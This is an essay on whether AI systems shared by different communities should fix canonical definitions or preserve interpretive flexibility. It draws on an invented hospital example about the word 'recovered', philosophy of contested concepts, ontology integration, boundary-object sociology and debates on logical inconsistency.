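# Should AI systems serving many communities enforce shared definitions or preserve interpretive flexibility?

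## What does it mean to fix a definition or leave it open?

One AI system often serves several communities, each with its own work, aims and usage of words, and they sometimes use the same word for different things. The people who build the system can impose a canonical definition, one official meaning that every user must apply, or preserve interpretive flexibility, which lets communities understand a shared word differently. Canonical definitions make records comparable and let outsiders check decisions against a known standard. Flexibility lets people who would never agree on a definition work together. Database designers met the same problem in the 1990s, when they tried to combine records that different organisations had kept in their own terms.

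In an invented example, a hospital's surgeons, a chain of physiotherapy clinics and an insurance company share an AI assistant that answers questions about patient files. All three use the word "recovered", but the surgeons mean that the wound has healed, the physiotherapists mean that the patient can walk, climb and lift as before, and the insurer means that the patient is back at work. A warehouse worker had surgery on a broken ankle ten weeks ago. The incision has closed, and she is back at work in a desk job her employer found for her, but she still cannot get down a flight of stairs without holding the rail. Somebody asks the assistant whether she has recovered.

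The patient is made up, but researchers and clinicians do define recovery differently. Recovery from low back pain has no universally accepted definition, according to *Prognosis of chronic low back pain*, the published design of a study that follows patients for a year. The researchers chose three definitions, based on pain, interference with function and work status. In *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome*, a systematic review, twelve papers used eleven different definitions. Definitions can differ even within one profession. The physiotherapists in *Experiences, views and perceptions of recovery following musculoskeletal trauma* defined full recovery as a return to the patient's state before the injury, but also as the point where the patient is happy with their level of function. They accepted that some badly injured people never return to their earlier state, which means those patients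 can never fully recover under the first definition.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts

A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Whoever applies the word has to choose among them. The meanings of "recovered" are related, which linguists call polysemy. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) contrasts this with words like "bank", whose river and financial meanings are unrelated but happen to share a form. Related meanings probably cause more trouble in a shared system, because the sentence still makes sense to a reader who has the wrong meaning in mind.

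"Recovered" may be general rather than ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) points out that "aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without having two meanings. Similarly, "recovered" might just mean "back in an acceptable state" and leave open which state. But a general term can still omit a detail that matters in practice. The same entry gives the example of "I ordered filet mignon", which does not specify cooked or raw, yet a diner who gets it raw will complain and a butcher's customer will not. The assistant faces the same gap when it has to give a yes or no about the warehouse worker. If the three communities do share a general meaning, though, they can build a common definition on it, which users of the two kinds of "bank" cannot do.

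A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002). "Tall" has one meaning, but no particular height at which it starts to apply. Choosing one meaning of an ambiguous word does not remove this problem. Suppose everyone accepts the insurer's sense of "recovered", "back at work". The questionnaire in *Prognosis of chronic low back pain* has separate answers for full-time work with full duties, full-time work with selected duties, and part-time work with either. Someone has to decide which of these answers count as "back at work" before the woman at the desk can be classed as recovered or not. One trial in the chronic fatigue review set its threshold at 70% of expected school attendance, on the grounds that many healthy adolescents do not attend full time either. That is a sensible reason for a threshold below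 100%, but hardly a reason to choose 70% over 75%.

Some words have several meanings but pose no such problem, because context makes the intended one obvious. If the insurer's file notes that the company "recovered an overpayment", "recovered" clearly means got back, not healed. Software may still misread the word, but there is a correct reading, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude such cases from their inquiry. The hard cases are those where more than one reading is legitimate.

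Some words are open because people disagree about what they *ought* to cover, even after understanding each other perfectly well. The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the classic account in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He imagined a game like skittles in which nobody keeps score and the title of "champions" goes to whichever side plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their own side the true champions. They know what rival supporters admire but think those priorities are wrong. No neutral rule can settle the dispute, because the supporters also disagree about how to judge the play.

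Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind. It must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and nobody can specify in advance what form it will take in new circumstances. Each party must also know that others dispute its usage, and must defend that usage against theirs. Because these five conditions don't rule out mere confusion, where people argue without noticing that they are talking about two different things, Gallie added two more. All parties must trace their usage to a common model whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves what the model achieved. Democracy was one of his examples. Some people take it to mean chiefly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, some the equal chance of every citizen to reach office,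 and some continuous participation in political life. All three groups claim descent from the same long tradition of revolt against inequality.

"Recovered" mostly fails this test. The surgeon does not think that the insurer misuses the word, and there is no revered original example of recovery from which both usages derive. That can change when the answer has consequences. If the insurer stops paying for treatment on the day a patient recovers, the physiotherapist may well insist that a woman who needs the rail has not *really* recovered, and the two are then arguing about what the patient is owed.

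Words like "fair" and "just" start out open. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) take six conceptions of justice from Western philosophy and ask how a designer would use each to redesign COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. A designer who believes that free exchange makes a distribution just would drop the prediction and put a price on liberty, much as the bail system already does. A designer who starts from need would consider the work, home and relationships that detention interrupts. Leaving a word undefined is a poor way to keep it open because, as Rydenfelt warns, some conception is used by default when nobody states one.

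The fact that a concept is contested also does not mean a system should keep it open. Gallie defended continued rivalry between uses of a concept only under strict conditions. He acknowledged that such rivalry could frustrate the activity the concept is meant to praise, or do more harm than good.

### Four ways to handle the word

Researchers who integrate databases have already identified most of the options. Wache, Vögele and colleagues, in *Ontology-Based Integration of Information*, surveyed about 25 systems that used ontologies, which are formal lists of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Some systems used a single ontology for all their sources. Others gave each source its own ontology and needed mappings, which are explicit rules for translating terms from one vocabulary to another. A hybrid group gave each source its own ontology but built them all from a shared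 set of basic terms. If separate definitions with and without mappings count as different choices, the designers of the medical assistant have four options.

They can adopt one canonical definition, such as the return of function. The assistant then tells everyone that the warehouse worker has not recovered, even the surgeon, who has finished treating her, and the insurer, whose records show her back at work. The benefit is that a count of recovered patients means the same thing everywhere. Wache and colleagues found that a single ontology works well when sources share nearly the same view of their subject but becomes difficult when one source's view differs. Authorities sometimes impose a definition anyway. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Supreme Court ruling that the tomato is a vegetable. The ruling was for tax purposes, and botanists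 could still call the tomato a fruit, so even a definition fixed by a court may be official only within certain limits.

If each community instead has its own definition, the assistant tells the surgeon and the insurer that the patient has recovered, and tells the physiotherapist that the patient has not. Each answer is right by the standards of the person who asked, and new communities can join without negotiating with anyone. Problems arise when an answer has to serve more than one community. The physiotherapist may misread a summary that the assistant wrote for the surgeon. If a hospital director asks how many patients recovered last year, the assistant has three totals and no basis for choosing one.

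One compromise is to share a loose core and let each community add detail. All three communities might agree that a patient has recovered when she has reached the goal of her care, while each defines that goal itself. The assistant would then report that she has met the surgeon's goal and the insurer's but not the physiotherapist's. Sociologists use the term "boundary object" for something loose enough for each group to adapt and stable enough for all to recognise as the same. The hybrid systems in the survey were stricter because their shared part consisted of exact basic terms, which for the ankle might be "wound closed", "manages stairs unaided" and "hours worked per week". Exact terms make the local definitions comparable, but Wache and colleagues note that a community cannot easily reuse its existing vocabulary and must rebuild it from the shared terms.

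If mappings join local definitions, each community keeps its own vocabulary and somebody writes the translations between them. When the physiotherapist asks about the surgeon's entry, the assistant says that the surgeon marked the patient as recovered, that this corresponds to "wound closed" in the clinic's terms, and that the entry contains no information about function. A careless rule that equated the two uses of "recovered" would lose that last point, and the woman would be discharged from physiotherapy. Wache and colleagues thought such mappings were very difficult to define in practice, partly because vocabularies also differ in how finely they divide things.

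### Where a meaning gets fixed

Few teams deliberately choose one of these four. Separate decisions determine what a word means in an AI system, and sometimes the people making them don't realize they are defining it.

- The data schema is the list of fields in a database and the values they may take. A yes/no box labelled "recovered" has no room for a patient whose wound has healed and who cannot manage stairs.
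- A labelling guide instructs the people who mark up examples for training or testing a model. If it directs them to mark every patient without an open wound as recovered, they will produce the surgeon's meaning thousands of times over.
- Training can instil a usage that nobody wrote down. A model that has seen far more insurance correspondence than physiotherapy notes may lean towards the insurer's sense.
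- Written policy covers the rules that a developer or a client organisation lays down for the system. AI companies train models on documents of principles that contain words such as "biased" and "legitimate", and those words need interpreting too.
- The prompt, the instructions that a model receives along with a question, can set a definition for one customer or one conversation.
- The answer itself is the last place. If nobody has settled the meaning earlier, the model settles it by writing "yes". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse when the model picks one of several legitimate meanings and bypasses the people who would otherwise have argued it out.

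Choices made early in this list limit the later ones. If the database holds only the yes/no box, no instruction in the prompt can recover the state of the ankle.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a real case involving the same word, "recovered". Until May 2020 the state of Oregon telephoned patients and counted them as recovered if they no longer had symptoms. The Oregon Health Authority's *OHA changes recovered cases reporting* (2020) explains that the state then stopped calling and redefined "recovered" as "alive 60 days after onset of illness". Because the label stayed the same, people with long-lasting illness counted as recovered. In October the agency stopped publishing the figure for cases after 1 May. Nationally, a Johns Hopkins University dashboard showed more than 960,000 recovered Americans in early July 2020, but the total included data from states that had no definition of the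 word or did not track recoveries, according to IPM Newsroom's *Reports On “Recovered” Covid-19 Cases Inconsistent And Incomplete*.

### How much people differ without knowing it

Officials in Oregon knew they had changed the definition, but designers may not realize there is anything to decide, because people are bad at noticing when others mean something different by a common word. Marti and colleagues, psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, measured both the differences and the failure to notice them.

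They recruited 1,799 Americans online and gave each of them one target word, either an animal such as "finch" or a politician such as "Joe Biden". Participants then saw 36 pairs of other items from the same domain and chose which item in each pair was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each pair appeared twice, which showed how consistent each person's answers were. On each trial, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

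To count the meanings in use, the researchers grouped people with similar answers into clusters. They did not fix the number of clusters in advance, but their model's starting assumptions favor a small number. Once *n* people have been assigned, the next one joins a cluster of size *x* with probability *x*/(*n* + 1) and starts a new one with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Before any answers are considered, the hundredth person therefore has a 1% chance of starting a new cluster. That chance rises if the person's answers fit the existing clusters badly. The model also allows for people answering inconsistently, at the rate they did when a question was repeated. Finally, the researchers estimated how many clusters their sample had missed, using a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in a forest from those they have caught. Its main term is *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the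 number of clusters with one member and *f*₂ the number with two, so many one-person clusters suggest that the sample missed many others.

People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, but agreement between people averaged 50%, which the researchers took to mean that two strangers are as likely to disagree as to agree. That figure must reflect something other than raw agreement, because raw agreement between pairs cannot average much below half when there are only two possible answers, and the reported range across words goes down to 33%. The clusters are a better guide to how much people agree. Samples of up to 100 people per word contained 5 to 13 clusters for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians, and estimates for the whole population reached 50. The chance that two random people fell into the same cluster was about 14 to 70% for animals, depending on the word, and 13 to 33% for politicians.

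Participants had little idea how many people agreed with them. Across most of the range of actual agreement, they guessed that about two-thirds of people would give the same answer, even when almost nobody else did. Their guesses rose only where actual agreement was very high.

A second experiment, with 1,000 new participants, used yes/no questions about 105 adjectives instead of similarity judgments and found about as many clusters, with 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but participants disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

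The researchers think their count is too low because they asked a fairly homogeneous group few questions. But people may be able to share a vocabulary despite such differences. Someone who finds a finch more like a whale than like a penguin can presumably still point to the same bird as everyone else, and *Avoiding Conflict*, an article on how speakers coordinate, argues that coordination does not require conceptual agreement. That seems right for finches, but "recovered" is a harder case because the difference in meaning changes which patients the word describes.

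The finding about people's guesses is more useful for designers, even though the study didn't look at surgeons or insurers specifically. If professionals overestimate agreement in the same way, all three communities will probably answer with a confident yes when asked whether "recovered" is clear. Asking them to sort the same twenty patient files would be a better test.

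## How do groups cooperate without agreeing on meanings, and when does that break down?

People run hospitals and museums together even when they mean different things by the same word, often without knowing it. Sociologists of work had long held that cooperation does not require consensus. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) accepted this and asked how people manage it, using the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. They found strict rules about how to collect and label animals, together with shared objects that each group could understand in its own way, though later readers have mostly remembered the shared objects.

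### What each group wanted

Annie Alexander, who had inherited a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908. She paid for the building, salaries and expeditions, and approved the spending in minute detail. She also collected animals herself and gave the museum more than 20,000 specimens. She wanted a record of California's wildlife, which she thought was vanishing as settlement spread, and was much less interested in evolutionary theory.

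Joseph Grinnell, her first director, needed the same animals for a different reason. Darwin had said little about the forces in the environment that drive natural selection, and Grinnell hoped to supply a theory of them. He therefore needed records of which species lived where, taken at the same places over many decades, so that scientists after his death could compare them. He also wanted to build a center of authority on the West Coast, so he told Alexander that the museum's own staff should write up its Alaskan mammals, although he admitted that the federal Biological Survey would be quicker.

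Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions, but they also wanted to take part in real science and hoped it would make conservation more respectable. Backwoods trappers mostly wanted money. In a 1911 letter, Alexander complained that she could hardly persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull, and that the extra care the museum required in skinning annoyed him. The university's administrators wanted prestige and donations, and they accepted a natural history museum as long as Alexander paid for it. She was upset when the university's president praised her work in terms of what it had cost, but Grinnell advised her not to resent it because these men did not know any better.

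All the groups came to accept that the museum should preserve samples of California's animals and plants, as intact and as well tagged as possible. Many also wanted to protect the state's nature. The rest took part for money, and Star and Griesemer include both the trappers and the university administration among them. The groups could leave unsettled why a specimen mattered, but because they shared a goal, the museum does not show that groups with nothing in common can work together.

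### Strict about how, silent about why

Grinnell's rules for collectors were exacting. According to a handout from his course, they had to number everything from an expedition in one series, including nests, eggs and animals killed on the road, and record the altitude and county where they found each item. The contents of an animal's cheek pouches went into small labelled envelopes or boxes, packed inside a stout box to prevent crushing. Collectors also had to punctuate properly and write full notes, even when the details seemed worthless, because nobody could anticipate what a later scientist would need.

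Grinnell's team needed accurate labels to find out why an animal lives in one valley and not in the next. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat". The team first used specimens and field notes to list the species present at each place. They then looked for groups of species that kept to the same area and mapped those areas. Finally, they overlaid maps of environmental conditions, such as temperature or rainfall, and ranked the conditions by how closely their boundaries matched those of the animals' ranges. A wrong locality on a label could distort each of these steps.

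Star and Griesemer call this methods standardization. The rules emphasized "how, and not what or why", so a collector with no interest in the origin of species could fill in the notebook well enough for a professional to use it. The rules also had to be simple, because collectors were already busy camping in the wilderness, outwitting animals and bribing farmers. Grinnell interfered with little else. Collectors could still enjoy their camping trips and keep private collections, while he remained free to build theories that most of them would never read.

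Rules like these also exclude things. In an essay translated for her posthumous German collection, *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017), Star recalls opening a box of the museum's papers in the university's Bancroft Library and finding a dried-up bluebird. It came with a letter from someone who had found the bird in the front garden and wanted to know what it was. The bird was useless to a biologist without a proper label or a note of its habitat. Grinnell apparently couldn't bring himself to throw it away, and filed it with the receipts.

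Star and Griesemer say nobody can manage such diversity through "a simple pluralism or a laissez-faire solution", so their museum case doesn't support a design that only gives each community its own definition. A hospital that followed Grinnell's method would require its surgeons, physiotherapists and insurers to record wound healing, stair climbing and hours of work in the same way, but let them keep disagreeing about which of these amounts to recovery.

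Rules about how to record something always partly reflect why it is being recorded, though. Collectors had to note the habitat because Grinnell's theory was about habitats. A trapper designing the form would probably have asked for the pelt's price. Star and Griesemer more or less acknowledge this when they describe the museum's protocols as a record of both the information Grinnell needed for his theory and the conflicts between the groups. Methods standardization lets people cooperate without arguing about meaning, but someone still has to decide what is worth recording.

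### Four kinds of boundary object

Star and Griesemer list six ways that groups with conflicting views can, in principle, share something. The groups can settle for a lowest common denominator, use a thing that each can reshape, or keep a store from which each takes what it needs. They can also ignore the features that don't concern them, work in parallel and exchange only standard items, or divide the work into stages. Dividing the work into stages would remove some of the hospital's trouble with "recovered" if the surgeon's part of the record ended when the physiotherapist's began.

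The museum combined several of these. Star and Griesemer argue that standard methods were not enough and that the groups also needed boundary objects, which each group could adapt and all could still recognise. A boundary object's meaning is loose in shared use and becomes more precise when one group uses it for its own work. The objects emerged as the groups worked together, without anyone at the museum setting out to design them. Star and Griesemer sorted them into four types but did not claim that the list was complete.

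The museum's collection was a *repository*, an ordered pile of things with a standard index. Repositories help when groups study different units. Amateurs were interested in the individual bird, whereas biologists wanted to learn about a species' distribution from a whole series of birds. Each could take what they wanted from the drawers without first agreeing on the collection's purpose, much as readers share a library.

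A species is an *ideal type*, a description that fits no individual exactly. This vagueness is useful because a collector can apply the name to an animal in a trap while a theorist uses the same name in an argument about evolution. Star described another example in her earlier work on British brain research. The physiologist David Ferrier mapped the functions of a monkey's brain by applying electric current to its surface, then copied the marked areas onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compared this to explaining the traffic in Cleveland with a plan of the Paris metro. The drawing was still a great success. It gave clinicians and laboratory researchers a common reference, and each group adapted it when they needed a real map. Its success is also a warning that a shared object can help people cooperate even when it is wrong.

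California was a boundary object with *coincident boundaries*, meaning that everybody drew the same outline but filled it in differently. The amateurs' maps emphasized campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same borders but were shaded to show ecological "life zones". The outline suited the university, which had a mandate to serve the people of the state, and it suited Grinnell, who needed a natural laboratory with clear edges. Nobody had to give anything up to agree on a state border, which is presumably why it worked so well as a starting point.

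The *standardized form* was the sheet that collectors filled in when they obtained an animal. A form can carry information a long way unchanged, and it removes local uncertainties, but it can also remove knowledge. Ferrier's colleagues gave the families of epileptic patients printed forms for recording seizures, with checklists of symptoms and times. The families added comments in the margins, such as that the patient had eaten too much hot soup or had gone out in the night air. The doctors filed the forms and ignored the comments. They may have been right to disregard the soup, but as Star notes, the families were in effect working as research assistants, and the forms had no place for much of what they reported.

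The four types allow very different amounts of flexibility. People could put almost anything inside the outline of California, but they could not add boxes to the form. For someone designing a shared record, the choice of type probably matters more than a general decision to be flexible.

### Star's test for artificial intelligence

Star also put the idea to computer scientists in *The Structure of Ill-Structured Solutions*, her chapter for a 1989 volume on distributed artificial intelligence. It dealt with systems in which several programs, each holding part of the information, solve a problem together. The programs receive updates at different times and can end up with contradictory information, with no central authority to correct them. Star pointed out that scientists work under similar conditions and still produce findings that hold up in many places. The scientists she had studied cooperated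 without good models of each other's work, although AI researchers generally assumed that cooperation requires mutual understanding.

Her main example was clinicians and laboratory researchers. A clinician wants to cure a particular patient soon and thinks in cases, while a laboratory researcher has more time, wants a general theory, and thinks in classes of events. When something unexpected interrupts the work, the clinician deals with it on the spot and leaves it out of the published case, but the researcher has to control or explain it. As a result, someone has to combine evidence that comes in different forms.

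Star's proposed mechanism resembled a "blackboard", a shared memory where programs of the time posted partial results for other programs to use. She wanted a whole system of blackboards because groups differ in several ways, such as the units they count in or how abstractly they describe things. She admitted that the solutions would be inconsistent, ambiguous and often illogical, but thought they would work. She believed researchers should study such objects rather than keep looking for one universal logical language.

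The chapter also proposed a new way to judge a system. In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person. Star objected that this leaves the verdict to individuals, who have no doubts about what a valid result looks like. She named her alternative the Durkheim test, after Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist who argued that individual pathology cannot explain why suicide rates differ between places. Testers watch a community design, accept, use and modify the system in real time. They consider it intelligent to the extent that it is useful for the community's work, can change, and can accommodate several points of view. Testing one component on its own reveals little, and the testers cannot wait until the design is finished, because the community has to take part in it.

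This test is incomplete because Star gives no procedure or pass mark, and she does not explain what to conclude when a system helps one community and harms another. Suppose the hospital's assistant saves the insurer a great deal of time but also leads to a few premature discharges from physiotherapy, so the insurer would pass it and the physiotherapists would not. For such conflicts, she points to negotiation, rules and precedent, which she groups under the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's term "due process". That seems sensible, but the hospital would still have to work out how to resolve the conflict.

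Star's later fieldwork is a better argument for the test than the chapter is. In the early 1990s she worked with the developer of the Worm Community System, which was meant to help biologists studying the genome of a nematode worm share data. She visited more than forty laboratories. People told her on the telephone that they used the system and liked it, but when she asked for a demonstration, several laboratories could not produce one. Someone would say that the system was around somewhere, or that an absent colleague had it, and then explain that they were using it in the sense that they were about to. They liked what they saw on the screen but could not make the system a reliable part of their working day, and they did not understand the developers' answers to their questions. A satisfaction survey would have counted these laboratories as happy users, but watching them work showed otherwise.

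### Why an ambiguous word is not enough

The concept of boundary objects became so popular that people applied it to almost anything. Star recalls that audiences kept asking her what is *not* a boundary object, and whether the Beatles or a national flag might be one. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), also published in English, she explained that much of the literature had concentrated on one of the concept's three components and neglected the other two.

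The best-known component of a boundary object is interpretive flexibility. A boundary object also has a structure, which comes from what the groups need to know and do together. The groups move back and forth between a vague version they share and detailed versions they tailor to their own work. For example, Grinnell's biologists could shade their life zones onto a map of California and still talk to collectors about the same state.

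Flexibility alone doesn't make something a boundary object, because then any ambiguous thing would qualify. People interpret the American flag in many ways, for example, but Star thought that noticing this doesn't get an analyst very far. She would rather have studied how the people who make, advertise and distribute flags manage to work together.

Star also limited the concept by scale. In *boundary objects*, a message she sent to a mailing list in 1997, she called it most useful "at a middle level of scale", for arrangements between communities that last a reasonably long time. A sentence spoken once is too small to qualify, and world peace is too large. Single words rarely qualify either. Star thought philosophers and linguists had better concepts for those, although a few words on the Rosetta Stone might have been a boundary object for the archaeologists and philologists who interpreted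 them together.

By this standard the word "recovered" is not a boundary object, however many meanings it has. The shared patient file might be one, if surgeons, physiotherapists and insurers all regularly add to it and each make it more precise for their own use. A designer who only leaves the word undefined provides the flexibility but not the structure or the movement back and forth. A single answer from the assistant is also a poor candidate because, as with a sentence spoken once, its readers usually have no way to adapt it and pass it back.

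Boundary objects do not last forever. Star argues that, over time, administrators and regulators try to standardize them and remove the difference between the vague shared version and the tailored local ones. Her example is geographic information systems, whose designers replaced older, more varied maps with coordinates and databases. Every standard produces residual categories, such as "none of the above", for whatever does not fit. The people who end up in those categories may build new boundary objects, and the cycle starts again. This cycle makes boundary objects hard to build on purpose. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a short online commentary on her article, suggests that engineers may struggle because they focus on the object and lose sight of the process that produces it.

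### When groups have no standard forms yet

*Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* (Lee, 2007) reports on more than 200 hours that Charlotte Lee spent between December 2001 and March 2003 with a team designing a travelling exhibition about wild and domestic dogs. Educators wrote the labels, exhibit designers planned the displays, a builder worked on construction, and scientists based elsewhere acted as curators. They had no standard way of describing an exhibit to one another, so they devised documents as they went along.

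One of these documents caused a long fight. The two curators wrote a large text with a chapter for each section of the exhibition and detailed suggestions for pictures, wall panels and kiosks. They regarded it as the plan, but the educators treated it as raw material and shortened and simplified it. The educators had good reasons. By one educator's account, the average visitor spends 30 seconds at a display, and even a diligent one spends only 20 minutes in the whole exhibition. One of the curators was stunned to find whole concepts changing or disappearing.

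The interpretive flexibility of the curators' text caused the trouble. Flexibility seems to have worked at the Berkeley museum because an amateur and a biologist could each draw their own map of California, whereas the curators and educators had to share one exhibition. Star and Griesemer mention a similar conflict in Mongolia, where local people used fossils for geomancy and also dissolved and drank them. They protected their sacred fossil beds from visiting paleontologists, who considered the fossils equally valuable. As in Berkeley, the two groups had different uses for the same objects, but a fossil that had been dissolved and drunk could not go to a museum. Open meanings are probably safest where each group can act on its own reading without using up what another group needs or overruling that group's reading. The hospital director who wants one total of recovered patients faces the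 same problem as the dog exhibition's team.

People on the project also used documents against each other. An exhibit designer drew a small theater that would display objects connected with myths and legends about dogs. The educators liked the idea, but the project was behind schedule and they would have to do much of the extra work. They discouraged the designer from showing the drawing to the curators because they feared the curators would insist on the theater. At the next meeting, the curators complained that the exhibition had too little about culture. The designer showed them the drawing, and they persuaded everyone else to accept the theater.

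Other documents looked more like the beginnings of a standard. A designer and an educator made a table showing the graphic artists which image went with which label. They invented column names and abbreviations as they filled it in, and still had to explain how to read it when they handed it over, so Lee does not count it as a boundary object, although she thinks it came very close. She calls artifacts like this "boundary negotiating artifacts" and describes five kinds, from private notes to documents meant to direct everyone else's work.

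Lee argues that boundary objects presuppose standards. Of the four types, repositories need a standard index and standardized forms are standardized by definition. She argues that maps and political borders also depend on agreed ways of measuring and drawing. The concept therefore explains cooperation that is already routine much better than it explains how strangers begin to cooperate. Lee does not propose a sharp division, and thinks the prevalence of boundary objects probably depends on how routine the work is.

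This criticism is only partly fair to the 1989 paper, because Star and Griesemer made standard methods half of their explanation. Lee replies that the original paper had already begun to separate the objects from the methods, giving the objects much more attention, and that later readers widened the gap. The paper also explains little about how the collectors came to accept the methods. It reports that the professionals mostly convinced them, and it describes the money and recognition that Grinnell could offer in return. A new partnership between equals has no sponsor or director, so it needs another way to get its members to accept shared methods.

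Lee also collects failures from earlier fieldwork. At a semiconductor equipment company, Bechky (1999) found that engineers understood their own drawings, but the people who assembled the machines found them too abstract. The misunderstandings ended when somebody talked through the drawing or produced something tangible. Subrahmanian and colleagues (2003) found that even a stable organisation had to keep updating its shared objects, and that a change in the organisation could make those objects useless.

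By definition, a boundary object satisfies the informational needs of every group that uses it. The engineers' drawings did not, so Lee concludes that they were not boundary objects. That follows from the definition, but it also means that a boundary object can never fail, because anything that fails does not count as one. The claim that boundary objects help groups to cooperate is then true by definition, and it is useless to a designer who needs to know beforehand whether a shared form will work.

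### Who sets the terms

Whoever chooses the shared object usually has more power than the others. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *boundary object*, Isto Huvila uses the example of archaeological reports to argue that creating a boundary object always expresses, to some degree, one group's dominance over others (hegemony). Such an object therefore may not be politically neutral or have everyone's consent. The same entry reports that Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard (2010) find the usual account too mechanical because it ignores the politics between groups and the motives of the people who choose the object.

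The Berkeley museum fits that description rather well. Alexander could hire and fire the staff. Collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition had to submit animals that met Grinnell's rules. Grinnell also had firm views on who could be trusted to apply them, and wrote that labelling should not be casually handed to a "25-cent-an-hour" girl. As far as the paper shows, the trappers and farmers had no say in the form.

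Star and Griesemer partly anticipated the objection. They name coercion, silencing and the "imperialist" imposition of one group's representations as other ways to deal with conflicting views, and in a footnote they thank an anonymous referee for drawing attention to the limits of a model based on cooperation. They also admit that their account has a managerial bias, because the university's central archive kept the papers of the people who ran the museum, while the records of the amateur collectors were scattered. They do not provide a way to tell willing cooperation from reluctant cooperation. A trapper who took the money and stopped hitting bobcats on the head would look the same in the archive whether he cooperated willingly or reluctantly.

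Star and Griesemer write that protocols which simply impose one group's vision on the rest "are sure to fail". Such protocols may often fail, but a study of a single museum, funded by its founder, cannot show that they always do.

These studies also cannot show how often cooperation without agreement breaks down. Star and Griesemer chose a museum that had survived for eighty years and had kept an archive. Star's other early case, the British brain researchers, also succeeded. Lee and Bechky found misunderstandings and quarrels, but each studied only one workplace. Counting published cases would not help much, because partnerships that collapse early seldom leave records or attract researchers. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose a set of collaborations as they began and follow all of them, whether or not they lasted.

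## Why did attempts at one vocabulary for everyone run into trouble?

Vocabularies that run into trouble are easier to study than partnerships that collapse, because they usually had funding, numbered versions and a published manual. Three such projects are Cyc, a store of common sense for computers; version 3 of HL7, a standard for exchanging health data; and the Ecological Metadata Language, which ecologists use to describe their measurements. These three can't show how often such attempts fail, since other shared vocabularies, such as the Gene Ontology, have lasted, but they are better evidence of how the trouble starts. Before the health and ecology projects began in the 1990s, one computer scientist had already argued that such trouble was unavoidable.

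### Why one contradiction matters

Carl Hewitt, whose term "due process" Star borrowed, thought that any large store of knowledge about the real world would contain contradictions. He argued in *Organizational Semantics* (1987) that an organisation's knowledge comes from many sources, at different times and places and from different points of view. In *Offices are Open Systems* (1987) he proposed due process, a procedure for weighing rival accounts, as central to how organisations handle information.

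People work around contradictory files all the time, but a program that reasons by classical logic has no defence against them. Suppose the hospital's database holds the surgeon's entry that the warehouse worker has recovered and the physiotherapist's entry that she has not. The program can now prove that she is allergic to penicillin:

1. She has recovered (the surgeon's entry).
2. So at least one of these is true: she has recovered, or she is allergic to penicillin.
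3. She has not recovered (the physiotherapist's entry).
4. So she is allergic to penicillin, because nothing else is left to make step 2 true.

The same steps also prove that she is not allergic. In symbols, *P* gives *P* ∨ *Q*, and *P* ∨ *Q* together with ¬*P* gives *Q*, whatever *Q* is. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives a shorter proof in *CYC*, a critique of the project. A conclusion follows from some premises if the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Contradictory premises cannot all be true, so every conclusion follows from them.

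A working program might never find this proof, since it usually searches only the entries that seem relevant. But if every statement has a proof, the system can no longer separate true statements from false ones, which, as Yuret (1997) points out in *Microtheories*, is the main function of a logic.

Yuret suggests that a program could avoid contradictions by storing every entry with who typed it and when, and answering a question with all the different answers and their sources. "The surgeon says she has recovered" and "the physiotherapist says she has not" don't contradict each other. But the program then has only a record of what people have said about the patient, and needs a further rule to conclude anything about her ankle.

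Another way out is to weaken the logic. Hewitt later designed a logic for this purpose, which *Formalizing common sense for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic(TM) reasoning* (2008) describes as classical logic without proof by contradiction. He noted that manufacturers already ship large software systems with thousands of known inconsistencies. Copeland had warned that logics of this general type tend to lose other rules too, often including the one used in step 4 above. Losing that rule would be serious, because ordinary reasoning, including medical diagnosis, relies heavily on ruling out alternatives.

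In 1987 Hewitt preferred to keep classical logic but confine it to microtheories, small models that are each consistent but may contradict one another. His example was the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. A program can deduce from a microtheory about emergency shutdown that the plant is safe on 1 July 1987, and from one about meltdown that it is not. Logic works well inside each microtheory but can't be used to choose between them. For that, Hewitt relied on debate and negotiation, without assuming any fixed common standard.

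### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, a leading advocate of logic in AI, thought Hewitt had given up on it too soon. In his draft *Comments on Carl Hewitt's "Organizational Semantics"* (1987), he agreed that microtheories were useful and that combining them was a problem. He proposed writing each one as a set of defaults, which are rules that hold unless something is abnormal. The program then assumes as few abnormalities as the known facts allow, a method called circumscription.

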